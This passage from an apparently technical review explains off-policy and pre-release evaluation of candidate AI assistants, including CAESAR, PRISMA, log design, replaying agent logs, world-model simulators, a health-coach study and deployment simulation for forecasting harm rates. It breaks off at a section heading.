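$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal V}\frac{1}{d^{\max}(s)}\Big]+\frac{S H^2 K}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where 𝒱 is the set of pairs visited in a round, d^max(s) is the highest probability with which any candidate reaches situation s, and S is the number of situations. The symbol Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The last term pays for finding out which candidate reaches which situation.

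Grouping is not always the best way to share data. Dann and colleagues give an example in which their method needs about √K times as many samples as running an equal mixture of the candidates and fitting a model of the environment.

### CAESAR: estimate roughly, design, then reweight

CAESAR, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, solves an approximate version of the minimax problem and evaluates every candidate from the resulting log. The design depends on each candidate's visitation distribution, which nobody knows in advance, so the algorithm starts with the rough estimates described in the section on coverage. These estimates need little data and are accurate enough for the design.

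The algorithm makes such estimates for every deterministic policy, because the best mixture may include policies that aren't candidates. Even with ten situations, three actions and 20 steps, there are 3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵, deterministic policies. The algorithm collects exploratory data that reaches every situation reasonably often, then reweights that data to estimate each policy's visitation one step at a time, so it doesn't have to run each policy separately. The amount of data it needs is polynomial in the numbers of situations, actions and steps.

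CAESAR then sets to zero any situation–action pair whose estimated visitation under a candidate is below

$$\frac{5\varepsilon}{14\,SA},$$

where A is the number of actions. The true visitation of such a pair is at most ε/(2SA), so all the discarded pairs together can contribute at most ε/2 to the value at any one step. Chen and colleagues discard them because they barely affect a value that the evaluator only wants to know to within ε. Strictly, that holds for a single step. Over H steps the total could reach Hε/2, and keeping it to ε/2 would require a threshold H times smaller. With 100 situations, 10 actions and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 3.6 in a million. For every pair that remains, the estimate is within 25% of the true visitation.

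The algorithm uses these estimates to solve the minimax problem as a convex program, then collects fresh episodes from the chosen mixture. Because the estimates are rough, the actual sampling distribution differs from the planned one, but again by no more than 25% for any pair.

#### Estimating the ratios

The evaluator still needs accurate ratios of visitation distributions, and the rough estimates aren't good enough. Chen and colleagues adapt a loss function from DualDICE, an earlier method for tasks with no fixed end:

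$$\ell(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\mu}\big[w(s,a)^2\big]-\mathbb E_{d^{\pi}}\big[w(s,a)\big].$$

For each pair, the loss ½μw² − dw is smallest at w = d/μ, the ratio the evaluator needs. The second expectation is hard to estimate because it is over the candidate's own visits, and the log contains no episodes from the candidate.

CAESAR works forward one step at a time. It weights the logged transitions from step h − 1 by the ratios it has already computed for that step, which gives how often the candidate would reach each situation at step h. In the earlier payment-screen example, the old assistant opens the screen in 40% of conversations and a candidate opens it in 80%, so opening the screen has a ratio of 2. Counting each logged arrival at the screen twice gives the candidate's 80%. CAESAR then multiplies how often the candidate would reach each situation by the candidate's action probabilities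 there to get the second expectation for step h.

The algorithm minimises the loss by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the ratios a little after each sample. Rarely visited pairs would normally make this slow, because the loss stays nearly flat as their ratios change. Chen and colleagues rescale the loss by the planned sampling distribution, so that its curvature differs by a factor of at most 5/3 between directions.

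So far, the error is guaranteed to be small only on average, and any one run could be badly off. The algorithm therefore repeats the ratio estimation on separate batches of data and keeps the median run, a technique known as median of means. If each run has at most a one-in-four chance of a large error, the median of N runs has a large error with probability at most e^(−N/8). At δ = 0.05, this requires 24 runs for one candidate, or 48 for the guarantee to hold for twenty candidates at once.

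#### The number of episodes

The total number of episodes that CAESAR needs is

$$n=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^4}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{h=1}^{H}M_h\right),$$

where M_h is the worst candidate's second moment at step h under the best mixture of policies. If all the candidates are identical, M_h is 1 at every step and n grows as H⁵/ε², whatever the number of situations. In the worst case, n grows as H⁵SA/ε². Apart from logarithmic factors, neither expression contains K, because a log that covers every situation and action serves any number of candidates.

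The factor H⁴ comes from estimating the ratios forward, one step at a time. Errors from earlier steps carry over into later ones, so the error added at each step has to be about H² times smaller than ε, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of that error. Once the ratios are known, the number of samples needed for the final estimate grows only with H². Chen and colleagues suspect that a loss covering all the steps at once would reduce H⁴ to H², but this is still an open question.

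Running K candidates separately takes a number of episodes proportional to KH²/ε². Ignoring constants, CAESAR's formula gives a smaller number only when K exceeds H³, even if the candidates are identical. For a 20-step task, that means more than 8,000 candidates, or more than 20 with the conjectured H². These formulas are upper limits, so CAESAR may need far fewer episodes than its formula gives, but Chen and colleagues report no experiments that would show this.

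A developer who wants only the best candidate can use CAESAR in rounds. In each round, the developer roughly estimates each candidate's value, drops those that are clearly behind, and designs a new log for the rest with a smaller error tolerance. The dropped candidates then no longer affect which actions the log has to cover.

### Where the two bounds differ

Chen and colleagues give an example in which Dann and colleagues' bound grows with K but their own does not. In it, K candidates each greet customers differently, and the greeting has no effect on what happens next. With a small probability p, the customer asks for a refund. All the candidates behave identically after the request, and only refund conversations affect the score.

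Dann and colleagues' method puts the candidates in separate groups after the greeting, which gives K separate outcomes. The probability that at least one of them leads to a refund request is about pK. Reaching a refund request again takes about 1/p attempts, so the expected number of these attempts is about pK × 1/p = K. For CAESAR, all the candidates have the same visitation distribution at the second step, so the second moment there is 1 for any number of candidates.

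This comparison leaves out the first step, where the K greetings add a term of K to both bounds. Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that none of the score is given at that step. But an evaluator who doesn't already know that the greeting is irrelevant has to try every greeting to find out. The example therefore shows an advantage for methods that recognise when different paths lead to the same situation, but it doesn't show that CAESAR as a whole needs no more data as K grows. Chen and colleagues say it's unclear whether their bound is better in every case.

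### PRISMA: learning from different actions

CAESAR and the grouping method treat each action as a separate unknown, so an outcome is informative only about candidates that would take the same action. PRISMA, the October 2026 algorithm of Dragazis and colleagues, removes this restriction for single decisions by assuming that the expected score is linear in known features:

$$\mathbb E[r\mid x,a]=\phi(x,a)^{\top}\theta .$$

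Here φ(x, a) is a list of d numbers describing the context and action, and θ is an unknown list of coefficients. A candidate's value depends only on its average features, φ_π, so the weights only have to reproduce that average:

$$w_\pi(x,a)=\phi_\pi^{\top}\,\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\,\phi(x,a),\qquad \Sigma_\mu=\mathbb E_\mu\big[\phi\,\phi^{\top}\big].$$

Suppose the features are a constant 1 and the share z of the price that the assistant refunds. The log contains only full refunds and refusals, in equal numbers, and a candidate always refunds 80%. Ordinary importance weights can't evaluate this candidate, because the log contains no 80% refunds. The feature-based weights are 0.4 for refusals and 1.6 for full refunds, which average 1 and give a weighted average refund of 80%. Their second moment is only 1.36. A candidate that refunds 120% of the price as a goodwill gesture gets weights of −0.4 and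 2.4. Negative weights are normal here, because feature-based weights aren't ratios of probabilities.

The estimate depends on the linear assumption. If refusals never do harm and full refunds do harm 10% of the time, the estimate for the 80% candidate is 8%. If partial refunds cause errors in the payment system and do harm 30% of the time, the estimate is still 8%, and nothing in the log shows that it is wrong.

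PRISMA measures the difficulty of a set of candidates by

$$\rho^*=\min_{\mu}\max_k\ \phi_k^{\top}\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi_k ,$$

the worst second moment under the best mixture of the candidates. Dragazis and colleagues prove that ρ* is at most d. With a separate feature for each of the eleven actions in the ten-candidate example, ρ* is 1.45, well below 11. It is higher than the earlier 1.23 because PRISMA mixes only the candidates, and every such mixture takes the common action 95% of the time. Their theorem also requires each candidate to show some variation in every feature direction, so strictly each candidate in the example would have to take the others' private actions at least occasionally.

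In the planning phase, the algorithm draws contexts and records what every candidate would do in each one. This takes K policy queries per context but no outcomes. The algorithm uses the responses to estimate the candidates' average features and the matrices that make up Σ, then chooses a mixture by convex optimisation. Since ρ* is unknown, it tries difficulty levels of 1, 2, 4 and so on, with a larger batch each time, until the mixture is good enough for the assumed level.

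The developer then deploys the mixture, records the outcomes and fits one set of coefficients by ridge regression, a linear fit that discourages large coefficients. Each candidate's estimated value is its average features, measured on a fresh batch of contexts, multiplied by these coefficients. The number of outcomes needed is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{C\,\max(1,\rho^*)}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log K\right),$$

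where C depends on the limits assumed for the features, the coefficients and the noise. Increasing the number of candidates from 20 to 1,000 raises the cost by only about a third when there are ten features.

The constants in the proof are too large for practical use. With twenty candidates, ten features, all three limits set to 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, PRISMA would collect about 3.9 billion outcomes even at the lowest difficulty level. It would also query all twenty candidates on two more batches of contexts of the same size. The separate A/B tests calculated at the start needed only 670,000 conversations. The theorem is useful for showing how the required amount of data grows, but the paper is purely theoretical, so experiments would be needed to find out how much data the method needs in practice. The paper also doesn't prove that every method needs an amount of data proportional to ρ*.

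Extending the method to conversations with many steps is another open problem. For a single decision, the context arrives before the candidate acts, so the developer can show the same context to every candidate. Later in a conversation, though, what the customer says depends on what the candidate has already done.

### Using expected scores in the design

The designs above aim only to cover what the candidates do, but some actions also affect the score more than others. Liu, Chen and Zhang design a logging policy that takes both into account. For a single decision with a known score q(a) for each action, they minimise the sum of the candidates' variances by choosing

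$$\mu(a)\ \propto\ \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \pi_k(a)^2\,q(a)^2}.$$

In the ten-candidate example with equal scores, this formula again gives the common action 86%. The result differs when one candidate is unusual. With nineteen identical checkpoints and one odd one, minimising the sum gives the odd candidate's action 19% of the log, for a second moment of 5.4, while the minimax design gives it half the log, for a second moment of 2. Minimising the sum is reasonable if the developer cares about average accuracy, but the minimax design is usually better for harm screening, because the odd candidate may be the dangerous one.

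For tasks with many steps, Liu and colleagues replace q² with a quantity that also includes uncertainty about what happens later. They learn this quantity from an existing log, use it to choose the next logging policy, and weight the new episodes step by step. Errors in the learned quantity make the design less efficient but don't bias the estimates, as long as the new policy still tries every action that matters.

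They tested the method on ten policies taken from different stages of training. The tasks were Gridworld, in which an agent moves around a grid, and simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics engine. These are the total numbers of new Gridworld episodes that each method needed to match the accuracy of 1,000 episodes divided equally among the ten policies:

| Method | 1,000 states | 27,000 states |
|---|---|---|
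| Run each policy separately | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Run each policy separately and share all the episodes | 1,264 | 1,568 |
| Design a separate logging policy for each candidate | 632 | 629 |
| Design one shared logging policy | 126 | 131 |

Designing a separate log for each policy saved more than a third of the episodes, and using a single shared design cut the remaining number to about a fifth. In the robot tasks, the shared design reduced the variance to about 10% of that from separate runs. The episode totals don't include the existing log used for the design. Sharing episodes without designing the log was worse than not sharing them, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the policies not being similar enough.

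#### High-scoring actions and rare ones

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies single recommendations, such as the item at the top of a streaming service's home page. It describes a trade-off between reward and coverage. Logging high-scoring actions more often reduces variance, but the log may miss actions that a candidate would take.

The right balance depends on what the developer knows. If neither the candidates nor the scores are known in advance, choosing actions uniformly at random gives the best worst case. If both are known and there is only one candidate, each action's share of the log should be proportional to the candidate's probability of taking it times the square root of the action's chance of success. For several candidates, Douglas and colleagues replace that probability with a combination based on the squares of all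 the candidates' probabilities, much as Liu and colleagues do.

In one of their simulations, there are 10,000 possible items and the candidate recommends the ten best. Under uniform logging, only one record in a thousand shows an item that the candidate would recommend. A log restricted to the ten items with the highest estimated scores was as accurate with 1,000 records as the uniform log with 100,000. But if noise in the estimates keeps one of the candidate's items out of the restricted log, collecting more data doesn't correct the error.

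Trusting noisy scores too much also increases the variance, so Douglas and colleagues recommend moving each score towards the average for its context before using it in the design. They also suggest simpler policies for companies that can't deploy the ideal one. These policies favour high-scoring items, and a single setting, similar to a language model's sampling temperature, controls how strongly.

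Collecting the best log for evaluating a known policy produces more of whatever is being scored than running the policy itself, which is useful for clicks but dangerous for harms. In the earlier refund example, the best log for estimating B's harm rate consists of 82.5% typed-account refunds, 17.5% card refunds and no plain replies. Collecting it takes only a fifth as many conversations as running B live, but money goes to the wrong account in 41% of them, so a developer could do this only in a simulator or test environment.

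### With only a deployment log

The episode counts above do not apply to an ordinary deployment log, because nobody chose its sampling distribution with these candidates in mind. If the old assistant never took the candidates' private actions, no algorithm here can recover those actions' outcomes without an assumption such as linearity.

The best design is still a useful benchmark. Suppose the old assistant took the common action 99% of the time and each of the ten private actions 0.1% of the time. Every candidate's second moment would then be 3.4, compared with 1.23 under the best design. A log collected with that design would be nearly three times as informative per conversation, and the developer can decide whether the gain justifies collecting one.

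If a linear model of the score is plausible, the developer can also use part of PRISMA. Dragazis and colleagues note that historical records can supply the planning contexts if they come from the same population. The developer can query each candidate on the logged contexts, compute its average features, and calculate φ_π^⊤Σ_μ^(−1)φ_π with Σ_μ computed from the log. A large value means that the log contains little information about that candidate, even under the linear assumption. PRISMA's guarantee for its designed mixture doesn't apply here, but ridge regression on the logged outcomes is still a reasonable estimator.

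These results are most useful for planning the next log. Suppose the current assistant always takes the common action, and the developer splits 5% of the next million conversations equally among the ten candidates, recording every propensity. Each candidate handles 5,000 conversations. With pooled propensities, the second moment of each candidate's weights is about 10.9, so the whole log gives each candidate an effective sample size of about 92,000.

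That gain comes almost entirely from the common action, which the current assistant has already tried hundreds of thousands of times. Each private action still appears only about 250 times, and the other conversations provide no information about it. If a candidate's harms come from its private action, the developer can estimate them no more precisely from the shared log than from the candidate's own 5,000 conversations. The 50,000 customers in the experiment also deal with agents that the developer hasn't yet evaluated, so those agents should first pass whatever tests are possible without customers.

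## Agents that write text and use tools over many steps

The assistant in the refund examples chose among three actions, and the developer knew the probability of each. A real assistant writes paragraphs and commands, which makes importance weights far more variable and harder to calculate, even if the developer designed the log carefully.

### When the action is a piece of text

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible replies of 200 tokens, so a log can contain only a negligible share of them. Two assistants that give the same answer will usually word it differently, and the weights treat each wording as a separate action.

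A reply of 200 tokens is also 200 decisions in a row, so the ratios multiply within each reply. If a candidate is as close to the old assistant on each token as policy A was on each refund request, the weight of one reply has a second moment of about 410, as calculated earlier for 200 steps. For a conversation with ten such replies, the second moment is about 10²⁶. Marginalised weights don't help, because whole conversations hardly ever recur.

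The diffusion world-model paper by Liu and colleagues reports episode weights measured for agents on four benchmarks. The candidates were trained agents that took a random action half the time. The natural logarithm of an episode's weight reached a magnitude of 18 on the benchmark with the smallest differences and 35 on the one with the largest. A logarithm of 35 corresponds to a weight of about 1.6 × 10¹⁵. Because weights could be that far above or below 1, they spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, depending on the benchmark.

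The software between a model and its tools also makes propensities harder to calculate. In one of the paper's household tasks, the model wrote a command to go to the garbage can, where it already was. The software couldn't match this to an available command, so it sent the agent to a cabinet. The exact propensity of going to the cabinet is the total probability of all the texts that the software would have converted into that command. Nobody can list all those texts, so Liu and colleagues used the probability of the executed command's own text instead.

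An outside evaluator may not have the propensities. The old model may run behind an interface that doesn't report probabilities, its developer may have deleted it, or the log may mix several versions. Recomputing the probabilities later can introduce the errors described earlier, which Landesberg and Narayan suspect come from mismatched tokenisation or randomness in the hosted model.

At temperature 0, a model always picks its most probable token, so in principle the logged reply had a propensity of 1 and every other reply had a propensity of 0. The log then lacks shared support with any candidate that would reply differently, even if the old model gave that different reply a probability of 0.4 before picking. Liu and colleagues collected their logs at temperature 0, so the token probabilities they used for weighting weren't the true propensities. A developer who plans to reweight a log should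 sample at a temperature above 0 and record the probabilities during sampling.

### Replaying the old agent's log

One way to avoid weights is to assume that the rest of a logged episode would have happened anyway. Developers of model routers, which choose the language model that handles each request, often assume this when they test a switch between models partway through a task. They substitute the second model's recorded output into the first model's log. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how wrong this assumption is for software-repair agents.

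The experiment used tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, both quantised (their weights were stored at reduced precision to save memory). One model worked on a task until it finished or reached 50 steps. Gonuguntla then forked the run at 30% and 70% of its length by repeating the earlier commands in a fresh copy of the environment. The other model took over from there in the swap arm, while the same model continued in the control arm to show how much a run changes without a swap. There were about 900 runs. The rebuilt environments were reliable, since 99.99% of the 11,702 repeated commands gave the same return code.

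The table shows how much the commands after the fork differed from those in the original run, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). It also shows the share of the original run's later states that were still valid, meaning that no command before them had changed.

| Model change | Fork | Difference, swap | Difference, control | States valid, swap | States valid, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
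| Small to large | 30% | 0.94 | 0.67 | 3% | 27% |
| Small to large | 70% | 0.75 | 0.49 | 34% | 63% |
| Large to small | 30% | 0.90 | 0.23 | 8% | 74% |
| Large to small | 70% | 0.61 | 0.16 | 39% | 86% |

After an early swap, the first command differed in 74% of runs when the large model took over (35% in the control) and in 77% when the small model did (6% in the control). A candidate that replaces the shop's assistant takes over from the first message, so early swaps are a closer comparison than later ones.

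The controls are important because divergence alone doesn't make a log misleading. The small model's control runs departed from the original at least 90% of the time, even at temperature 0, but its log is still a fair sample of how that model behaves. The difference between swap and control indicates that replay describes the wrong agent. The controls also show that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee deterministic behaviour on every server, which is another reason to distrust propensities inferred from settings. The measure compares exact command strings, so two commands with the same effect can count as different.

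Gonuguntla also tested whether replay predicts outcomes. The replay evaluator predicted the result of each switch from the second model's own complete run on the same task. It agreed with the real result in 97% to 100% of cases, but nearly every run failed, so always predicting failure would have done slightly better. The evaluator missed all three real successes, and the two successes it predicted didn't happen.

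These five cases are weak evidence about outcomes. The three missed successes came from only two tasks, and the models solved 0% to 3% of tasks without a swap. The study used one model family and one scaffold, with 30 tasks in each set of runs. The evidence that the agents' actions diverge is much stronger, because it comes from hundreds of forks and appears in all six sets of runs.

Replay is importance weighting with every weight set to 1. The study didn't test properly calculated weights, but Gonuguntla expects them to fail over 50 steps of free text. Researchers could use forked runs to check any such estimator.

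### Covering the hidden states is not enough

Agents rarely observe everything that affects the outcome. A customer may have a second bank account that never comes up, or a server may have a setting the agent never checks. Theorists model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the environment has a state but the agent sees only part of it. If there are only a few hidden states, the log might cover all of them well even though no conversation repeats.

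Earlier work showed that this kind of coverage can be enough for candidates that act only on what they currently observe. In *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, Zhang and Jiang (2025) studied candidates that act on the whole history. They proved that evaluating these candidates is intractable in several settings for methods that don't model the environment, and that a simple method that models it can avoid some of the difficulty. They left open the case where the logging policy also acts on its history, as any assistant that rereads the conversation does.

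Jajoo proved in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (September 2026) that this case can also require exponentially many episodes. The proof uses an agent moving along one of two identical-looking lanes, lane 0 and lane 1. At each step, the agent can continue in its current lane or pass through one of two gates, one leading to lane 0 and the other to lane 1. At the end, it scores 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1. The evaluator knows everything about the environment except which lane the agent enters if its first action is to continue.

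The candidate always continues, so its value is either 1/4 or 3/4, depending on that unknown lane. The old agent continues at the first step with probability 1/3. Until it has used a gate, it continues at each later step with probability 2/3. Once it passes through a gate, its lane no longer depends on where it started, so the rest of the episode contains no information about the candidate's value. The share of informative episodes is therefore

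$$p_H=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac23\right)^{H-2}.$$

The number of logged episodes needed to estimate a candidate's value to within 1/8 grows in proportion to (3/2)^H, where H is the episode length, even for the best possible estimator with unlimited computing power. A 90% chance of reaching that accuracy takes 43 logged episodes when H = 4 and 143,982 when H = 24. Seven live episodes of the candidate are enough at any length.

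Nevertheless, the log satisfies three coverage conditions with constants that don't worsen as episodes get longer:

- **Action coverage:** after every history, the old agent takes each action with probability at least 1/6.
- **Belief coverage:** after the first step, the old agent is in each lane in at least a third of episodes.
- **Outcome revealing:** what happens later in the log differs enough between the lanes to tell them apart. This holds because, after using a gate, the old agent tends to choose the same gate again.

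If the log recorded the lane, the ratios of visitation distributions would be at most 12 at every step, and four episodes would be enough. But the lane is hidden, so the evaluator can't calculate those ratios.

The shop could have a similar problem with a payment tool that sometimes opens in the wrong currency, which restarting the tool always fixes. If the old assistant restarts the tool at some point in nearly every long conversation, the log contains almost no information about a candidate that never restarts it.

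Whole-episode weights would reveal the problem in Jajoo's example, because nearly all of them would be zero and their second moment grows as fast as the number of episodes needed. The result is therefore a reason not to replace those weights with a claim that the log covers the underlying states. It is a worst case, so typical tasks may be easier. The outcome-revealing condition averages over what the old agent remembers, and a stricter condition that accounts for its actual history could rule the example out.

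Jajoo used ChatGPT to help develop the theory, but the main proofs have been verified in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

### Learning a simulator from the log

A developer can train a world model on old episodes to simulate how the environment responds to actions, then run the candidate in the simulation instead of reweighting the episodes. This doesn't require propensities or coverage, but it assumes that the world model is accurate even for actions the old agent rarely or never took.

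Liu and colleagues built ADWM, a small world model with 7.4 million parameters. An encoder converts each observation, such as a web page, into a list of 64 numbers. A diffusion model produces the next observation by starting from random numbers and removing noise over 50 steps, taking into account the history and the candidate's latest action. Another component converts the result into eight "soft tokens", vectors that the candidate's language model can read in place of text. The candidate then writes its next action, and the process repeats until the world model predicts the end of the episode. Producing a whole observation at once avoids errors that build up from token to token, but errors can still build up from one step of the episode to the next.

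Liu and colleagues used four benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require several documents), ScienceWorld (science experiments in text), ALFWorld (household tasks in text) and WebShop. Each log had 256 to 744 episodes from agents other than the candidate. To create candidates of varying quality, they made trained agents act at random 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. They then ran every version in the real environment to check the estimates.

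The estimated values were far too high:

| Trained agent | Estimate, no random actions | True value | Estimate, all random actions | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.508 | 0.165 | 0.364 | 0.065 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.589 | 0.141 | 0.478 | 0.016 |
| ALFWorld, first version | 0.554 | 0.153 | 0.541 | 0.000 |
| ALFWorld, third version | 0.792 | 0.250 | 0.778 | 0.000 |
| WebShop | 0.484 | 0.073 | 0.458 | 0.032 |

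An agent that acted entirely at random on ALFWorld failed in all 72 real episodes, yet one estimate of its value was 0.778. Some of this error may come from repeating successful episodes five times in training to compensate for their rarity. The paper states that it tests rankings and not the accuracy of the values. A developer couldn't use estimates like these to decide whether a harm rate is acceptable.

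The rankings look better. Liu and colleagues measured them by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and −1 for a reversed one. Over six comparisons, the world model averaged 0.82. Self-normalised importance weighting averaged 0.48, doubly robust estimation −0.15 and ordinary importance weighting −0.61. Two methods that predict scores without weights, fitted Q evaluation and a direct method, averaged 0.10 and −0.07.

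However, five of the six comparisons only ranked versions of a single trained agent that differed in randomness. Simply ranking the more random versions lower, without using any data, does as well as the world model on HotpotQA and WebShop and better in the other three. Liu and colleagues noticed a similar problem with standard fitted Q evaluation, which had a correlation of about 0.9 in every comparison because it automatically gives more random agents lower values. They changed the method to remove this advantage. The sixth comparison is more informative because it includes two different trained agents. The world model's correlation there was 0.81, but randomness still accounts for some of the differences.

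The rankings also varied between runs of the simulation. With the third ALFWorld agent, correlations ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 across the five random seeds. The reported 0.80 was computed after averaging the estimates across seeds.

#### A bias towards familiar situations

The simulator also steers its observations towards futures that suit the candidate, which can hide harms. An episode's correct probability under the candidate is its probability under the old agent multiplied by its importance weight, the product of the ratios π/μ. Liu and colleagues treat μ as unknown, so they leave out the division by μ. Even at full strength and with a perfect model of the logged episodes, this gives exactly the candidate's distribution only if the product of the old agent's probabilities is the same for every episode, though they say it always does. In general, the simulator will favour observations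 after which the two agents would act alike.

Suppose 10% of customers type in an account number. The old assistant refuses to use it 99% of the time, but a candidate refuses 20% of the time and otherwise sends the money to that account. The two assistants reply identically to all other customers. At full strength, the steering would reduce the share of simulated customers who type in an account number from 10% to about 2%. The estimated harm rate would then be less than a quarter of the true one, even if the simulator had learned customers' behaviour perfectly.

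The experiments used weaker steering, so their bias should be smaller. Steering may help with ranking, since removing it reduced the rank correlation on WebShop from 0.90 to 0.30. For estimating harm, though, a developer should let the simulated customer respond only to what has already happened.

#### Checking the simulator

Developers normally check a simulator by measuring its prediction error on logged episodes held out from training. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between this error and the accuracy of the final estimates. The held-out episodes come from the old agent, so they can't show how accurate the simulator is for unfamiliar actions. For the earlier candidate that asks about sending the money to another account, importance weighting would at least signal a problem through a low mean weight, but a simulator would generate a made-up customer reply with no sign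 that anything was wrong.

Rare harms are especially hard to learn. The smallest ALFWorld log had about nine successes in 256 episodes, and a harm that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would probably not appear in a log that size.

### Reducing text to a few decisions

A developer can also ignore the exact wording and compare agents on a few broader decisions, such as which tool to use. This is what the refund example did when it treated every possible message as a plain reply, a card refund or a typed-account refund. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) gives the general method. If c is a description of the action, such as its category, the weight is

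$$w=\frac{\pi(c\mid x)}{\mu(c\mid x)},$$

where π(c | x) is the total probability of all the candidate's actions that fit the description. The log now needs shared support only for the descriptions. In exchange, the method assumes no direct effect, meaning that the action affects the score only through its description. Once the context and the category are known, the exact wording must make no difference.

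Suppose a candidate chooses among the three kinds of reply exactly as often as the old assistant, but copies typed-in account numbers less accurately, so its typed-account refunds do harm 80% of the time instead of 50%. Every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is 100%, but the estimated harm rate is 0.0059 when the true rate is 0.0089. *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (Shimizu and Forastiere, 2023) calls the no-direct-effect assumption unrealistic and proposes an estimator that is unbiased under weaker conditions.

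The assumption is unnecessary if the same language model writes the text for both agents. Let g(a | x, c) be the probability that the model writes text a after deciding on c. Then g cancels:

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}=\frac{\pi(c\mid x)\,g(a\mid x,c)}{\mu(c\mid x)\,g(a\mid x,c)}=\frac{\pi(c\mid x)}{\mu(c\mid x)}.$$

This works for a candidate that changes only the rule for when to issue a refund, but not for a new checkpoint or for a new system prompt that also changes how the assistant writes.

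#### A health coach with real users

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied this approach to a health coach that analysed data from people's wearable devices. Seven students had 350 turns of conversation with the coach and rated 280 of them. Ozolcer and Bae reduced each turn to two decisions: which tool to use (web search, running code, email or none) and whether to reply concisely or in detail. The candidates differed only in how they made these decisions, and the same language model wrote the replies for all of them.

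The system hadn't recorded propensities, so Ozolcer and Bae trained classifiers to predict the coach's decisions from the conversation and facts about the user. The predicted probabilities were off by about 16 percentage points on average for tool use and 5 points for style. They capped weights at 50, which changed at most 0.29% of them, or about one turn. Extreme weights are common when weighting whole texts, but they were rare here because there were only eight combinations of tool and style. But errors in the estimated propensities would remain even with a much larger log.

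They compared four policies on a combined score for user ratings, successful tool use and engagement:

| Policy | Estimated combined score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.044 | −0.045 to 0.198 |
| Always use a tool | 0.304 | 0.001 to 0.524 |
| Use simple rules | 0.006 | −0.111 to 0.174 |
| Adjust the rules to the user's health literacy | 0.113 | −0.016 to 0.284 |

Always using a tool had the highest combined score, but the intervals overlap. The ranking also depends on the weight given to each part of the score. On the unweighted measure of tool success and engagement, always using a tool came last, at 0.229, and never using one came first, at 0.328.

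The average also hid differences between users. For people with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered the estimated tool-and-engagement score by 0.315 and satisfaction by 1.436 standard deviations, compared with never using one. For people with high literacy and low confidence, always using a tool raised both. The seven students were divided among four such groups, an average of fewer than two per group, so these differences may reflect individuals rather than types of user. Checking subgroups is still sensible, because a candidate with an acceptable average harm rate could be dangerous for a particular kind of customer.

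Ozolcer and Bae evaluated each turn separately and didn't claim to estimate the value of a whole conversation. Their estimates use the situations that the old coach reached, so they leave out any effect of a tool choice on what the user does next. In the earlier payment-screen example, this approach would miss the candidate's extra harm. Multiplying the weights over a conversation would account for such effects, but the variance would again grow with the number of turns.

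## Regenerating the next response from logged conversations

The health-coach study reweighted logged turns. A developer who can run the candidates can evaluate single turns without reweighting. The developer gives the candidate a prefix (a logged conversation up to one of the customer's messages), lets it write the next reply, and checks that reply for harm. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four releases in the GPT-5 series.

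### The procedure

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, keeps each conversation up to that message, and deletes everything after it.
2. The candidate writes the next response to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
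4. The developer fixes a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and a language model uses it to label the responses. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast.
5. If the developer releases the candidate, the same graders label a sample of its real conversations, and the developer compares those rates with the forecasts.

The same prefixes can be used for any number of candidates, but each candidate has to write its own responses. With 200,000 prefixes, the shop's twenty candidates would have to write 4 million responses, and the developer would have to grade them all.

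When each candidate generates its own responses, precision no longer depends on how closely it resembles the old assistant. With n prefixes, the standard error of a small rate r is about √(r/n). At a rate of 10 in 100,000, a sample of 200,000 would contain about 20 harmful responses, which gives a standard error of 22% of the rate. Relative to the rate, the error grows as harms get rarer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest frequency the method could be expected to measure in its experiments.

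These rates are per response, while the harm rates in earlier sections were per conversation. If conversations average ten responses, a rate of 35 per 100,000 responses could mean up to 350 harmful conversations per 100,000.

No customer receives the new response, so its outcome can't be observed and a grader has to judge the response instead. This works for harms that are visible in the response itself, such as a false claim about what a tool returned. The shop's grader would also need the customer's records to recognise a payment into the wrong account.

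Grading is harder when the score depends on how users react. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies logs in which the same user characteristics affect both which model people use and how they judge its output. It proves that a small randomised experiment and the candidates' responses to stored contexts are together enough to recover each model's value. The large log only reduces the estimation error.

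Comparing a forecast with the harm rate measured after release doesn't reveal the grader's mistakes, because the same grader produces both numbers. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, and the true harm rate is 1 in 100,000. About ten of every eleven flags would be false, yet the forecast could match the later measurement perfectly.

### What the method assumes about prefixes

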